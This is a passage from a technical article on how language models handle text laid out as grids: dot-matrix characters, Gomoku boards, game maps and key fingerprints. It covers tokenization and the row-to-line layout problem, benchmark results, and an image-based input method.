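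One pair of answers suggests that some models could read the grid. Given the dots of an exclamation mark, Claude Sonnet 4 described a vertical line with a small dot below it and correctly answered "symbol". Claude 3.7 Sonnet also found the right cells, describing a vertical line with a small filled rectangle at the bottom, but it wrongly concluded that the character was a lowercase i, whose dot is at the top.

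### From a grid to a line of text

Zhao and colleagues describe the task as a test of reasoning about character structure "without a standard tokenizer". The character itself bypasses the tokenizer, but the 256 digits of its grid still go through it. A model could fail because the tokenizer merges the digits, or because the model receives a two-dimensional shape as one long line.

A small example separates the two problems. Take a letter T, three cells wide, in a grid with three rows of five, and the same T moved one cell to the right:

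| Row | T | Tokens, digits in threes | T moved right | Tokens, digits in threes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01110 | 011, 10 | 00111 | 001, 11 |
| 2 | 00100 | 001, 00 | 00010 | 000, 10 |
| 3 | 00100 | 001, 00 | 00010 | 000, 10 |

Many tokenizers split long numbers into groups of three digits, as in the middle column. Moving the T by one cell then changes every token, so a model that has learned to recognise the first pattern of tokens hasn't necessarily learned the second. Tokenization therefore makes the task a little harder. But only eight different groups of three can occur in such a grid, and they also occur in ordinary numbers, so a model has far less to learn than it does for the spelling of English words.

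The second problem remains even if every digit is its own token, which a developer can often arrange by putting spaces between the digits. With a line break after each row, the cell in row r and column c, both counted from 0, comes at position

p = (w + 1) × r + c,

where w is the width of the grid and each cell and line break counts as one position. The filled cells of the first T are at positions 1, 2, 3, 8 and 14. Nothing in that list looks like a T until the model has worked out that 2, 8 and 14 lie one below the other because they are 6 apart.

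In a grid with 16 cells per row, a cell and the one below it are 17 characters apart, counting the line break. Cells that touch on a diagonal are 16 or 18 apart, and only neighbours in the same row are next to each other in the text. If the digits are grouped in threes, each row becomes six tokens plus one for the line break, so a cell and the one below it are seven tokens apart and in the same position within their tokens. This at least keeps the columns aligned. A tokenizer that merged runs of zeros of any length would split each row in different places, so the number of tokens between vertical neighbours would vary from row to row.

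Zhao and colleagues' printed examples leave out the grids, so it isn't clear from the paper which of these layouts the models received. They also report no comparison between layouts, which would have directly tested whether merged digits matter.

In their tests, models named 27.7% of the digits and 0.1% of the Korean syllables. The tokenizer can't explain this gap if it groups the grid's digits by a fixed rule, because it then cuts the grid in the same places whether the dots form a 7 or the syllable 쏠. Part of the gap comes from the number of possible answers, since a model that guesses has a one in ten chance with digits and almost none with Korean syllables. The rest probably comes from the complexity of the shapes and how much a model has learned about them. People read the Korean grids, so 16 × 16 cells are usually enough to draw a recognisable syllable, though people have the advantage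 of seeing the grid as a picture.

Further training also helped, without any change to the tokenizer. The reinforcement learning that improved Qwen2.5-14B on other TASE tasks raised its dot-matrix score from 3.18% to 11.52%, more than twice GPT-4o's, although the training may have included some of the test characters.

The same geometry applies to pictures made of ordinary characters. *Visual Perception in Text Strings* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2024) introduced ASCIIEval, a benchmark of these pictures. It is one of only two earlier tests that Zhao and colleagues list as having a task like the dot matrix. The other is BIG-Bench, a large mixed collection that includes some recognition of character art. Character art gives a model slightly more help than a dot matrix, because a slash shows the slant of a line while a 1 shows only that a cell is filled.

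### Boards, maps and fingerprints

If turning a grid into a line were the main obstacle, models should fail at any task that depends on which cells are above one another. Hou and colleagues tested this as part of SubTokenTest, their benchmark of practical letter tasks, using three kinds of grid:

- **Gomoku boards.** Each board has 15 rows of 15 letters without spaces, where B is a black stone, W a white one and E an empty point. The model has to decide whether black, white or nobody has five in a row.
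- **Maps.** The model answers questions about maps from Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and FrozenLake, a simple game often used to train software agents.
- **Fingerprint images.** Some security software turns an encryption key into a block of symbols so that people can notice by eye when the key has changed. The model gets two such blocks and has to list the position of every character that differs.

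The table gives the percentage of correct answers, except for the fingerprints, where it gives an F1 score with 100 as perfect. The last two columns are the same model with less and more reasoning:

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini, low | o4-mini, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gomoku, rows and columns | 36 | 97 | 53 | 93 | 77 | 97 |
| Gomoku, diagonals | 34 | 94 | 30 | 81 | 42 | 97 |
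| Sokoban map | 48 | 98 | 79 | 99 | 74 | 89 |
| FrozenLake map | 59 | 99 | 93 | 99 | 79 | 87 |
| Fingerprint images | 4 | 98 | 7 | 97 | 58 | 95 |

GPT-4 did little better than guessing on the Gomoku boards, where guessing scores about 33% because there are three possible answers. GPT-5 read nearly all of the boards correctly. With more reasoning and the same tokenizer, o4-mini's score on diagonals rose from 42% to 97%.

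Hou and colleagues attribute the failures of models like GPT-4 and V3 to tokens that contain several stones. This is more plausible for Gomoku than for dots. The letters B, W and E form common strings, including "WE" and "WEB", so a tokenizer is likely to split rows in different places, which misaligns the columns. But the researchers report no test with spaces between the letters, and even with spaces the task would be hard to do in one step. A 15 × 15 board has 572 places where five stones could form a line, 330 in rows or columns and 242 on diagonals, and a model that answers quickly has to check them all almost at once.

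Diagonals were harder than rows and columns for V3 and for o4-mini with little reasoning, although there are fewer of them to check. On these boards, neighbouring stones on a diagonal are 15 or 17 characters apart, whereas those in a row are adjacent. This fits the idea that the two-dimensional layout is a separate source of difficulty.

On Sokoban maps, GPT-4 named the object at given coordinates 92% of the time, gave the coordinates of a named object 40% of the time, and correctly described the squares around a position 8% of the time. All three questions concern the same kind of map, so tokenization obscures the same amount in each. The object at given coordinates is easier to guess, because a map contains only a few kinds of object. Describing the surrounding squares depends most on neighbouring rows, and GPT-5 got 92% of those questions right.

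Reasoning models do well because they write the board out cell by cell, much as they spell out a word. R1 uses about 13,800 tokens per board to do this, and the copying can still go wrong. Hou and colleagues print a transcript in which a reasoning model tries to copy the row BEBWWWEBEWWWWEB, which has 15 letters. It keeps writing four W's instead of three in the first run, so it counts 16 letters. It suggests that the question contains a typing error, recounts many times, and finally drops the last letter to make the row fit. From the end of that run onwards, its copy places every stone one column too far to the right, which would break any vertical or diagonal line through that part of the row. The model answers that nobody has won, when in fact black has.

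Hou and colleagues classify this as overthinking. It also looks like a tokenization error, because the model had to recover a run of identical letters from a token or two and got the length wrong, as GPT-4o mini did with strings of a's and b's. Recounting didn't help because the model kept counting its own faulty copy.

#### Reading the cells and recognising the shape

R1 got 93% of the Gomoku rows and columns right and scored 97 out of 100 on fingerprints, but it scored only 18.70% on TASE's dot matrices, although the grids are of similar size. Since R1 can list every changed symbol in two fingerprint images, it has no general difficulty with reading cells or lining up columns, so its low score on dot matrices must have another cause.

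Models probably know too little about what characters look like as dots. A Gomoku question can state the rule in a sentence, and a model can apply it square by square, but no such rule turns 256 dots into 花. The model has to compare the pattern with shapes it has learned, and text rarely describes the shapes of characters. That would also explain why models recognised a 1 or an H, whose shapes are easy to put into words, but could hardly name any Korean syllable.

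R1's score may be too low, though. Zhao and colleagues limited answers to 16,384 tokens, and R1 used nearly that many on an average Gomoku board. If the limit included its reasoning, some of its dot-matrix answers may have been cut off before it gave a result, and those would count as wrong. V3, which doesn't reason at length, scored 9.84%, so reasoning still roughly doubled the score. R1's result also doesn't show why weaker models fail. GPT-4o scored 4.51%, and it may have failed at the earlier step of reading the cells.

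### Showing the text as a picture

A model that also accepts images could receive the dots as a picture, and then it wouldn't have to reconstruct the rows and columns. Neither TASE nor SubTokenTest includes that comparison, but *See the Text* tries the idea on ordinary writing. Its method, SeeTok, replaces the tokenizer as follows:

1. Draw the text in a small font, 7 pixels high, on a strip 14 pixels tall and 3,584 wide.
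2. Cut the strip into 256 squares and pass them to the image encoder of an existing model.
3. Combine every four neighbouring squares into one list of numbers, which takes the place of a token's embedding.
4. Let the language model write its answer in ordinary tokens.

The researchers then fine-tuned the image encoder and the language model on 658,000 instructions drawn as images, because models rarely receive instructions in that form. They report these scores for Qwen2.5-VL, an Alibaba model with 3 billion parameters that reads both text and images:

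| Task | Text input | Image input | Image input after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | 57.99% | 63.83% | 64.98% |
| Unscramble a word | 10.94% | 11.87% | 12.50% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 61.91% | 32.31% | 52.52% |

The first two columns give the cleanest comparison because the model is the same and only the form of the question changes. Letter counting improved by almost six points, even though the same switch halved the score on exam questions. Zheng and colleagues saw the same combination when they gave Llama one token per letter. In both cases, the benefit of visible letters may be larger than the scores suggest.

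The gain came even though the image input doesn't separate the letters. Each of SeeTok's lists of numbers covers about four and a half ordinary tokens of English, or roughly 20 characters. If models miscounted simply because too many letters were packed into one unit, images should have made the miscounting worse. The difference is that the encoder computes each list from the shapes of the letters, which a token ID doesn't show.

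Even so, the model miscounted more than a third of the time with the letters in view, so hidden letters can't explain many of its errors. After fine-tuning, it unscrambled only about 50 more words out of 3,200 than it had from text, and it still failed on seven out of eight.

The way SeeTok represents words may be part of the reason. The researchers swapped letters inside the words of a sentence ("Huamn mnid deos not raed ervey lteter") and measured how similar the model's representations of the original and scrambled versions were. The similarity was 0.88 when the text was given as images and 0.60 when it was given as tokens, where 1 means identical. They count this as a strength, and the image version lost fewer points on exam questions with typos. But a representation that hardly changes when letters trade places is of little use for working out their order, which a model needs to know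 to unscramble a word.
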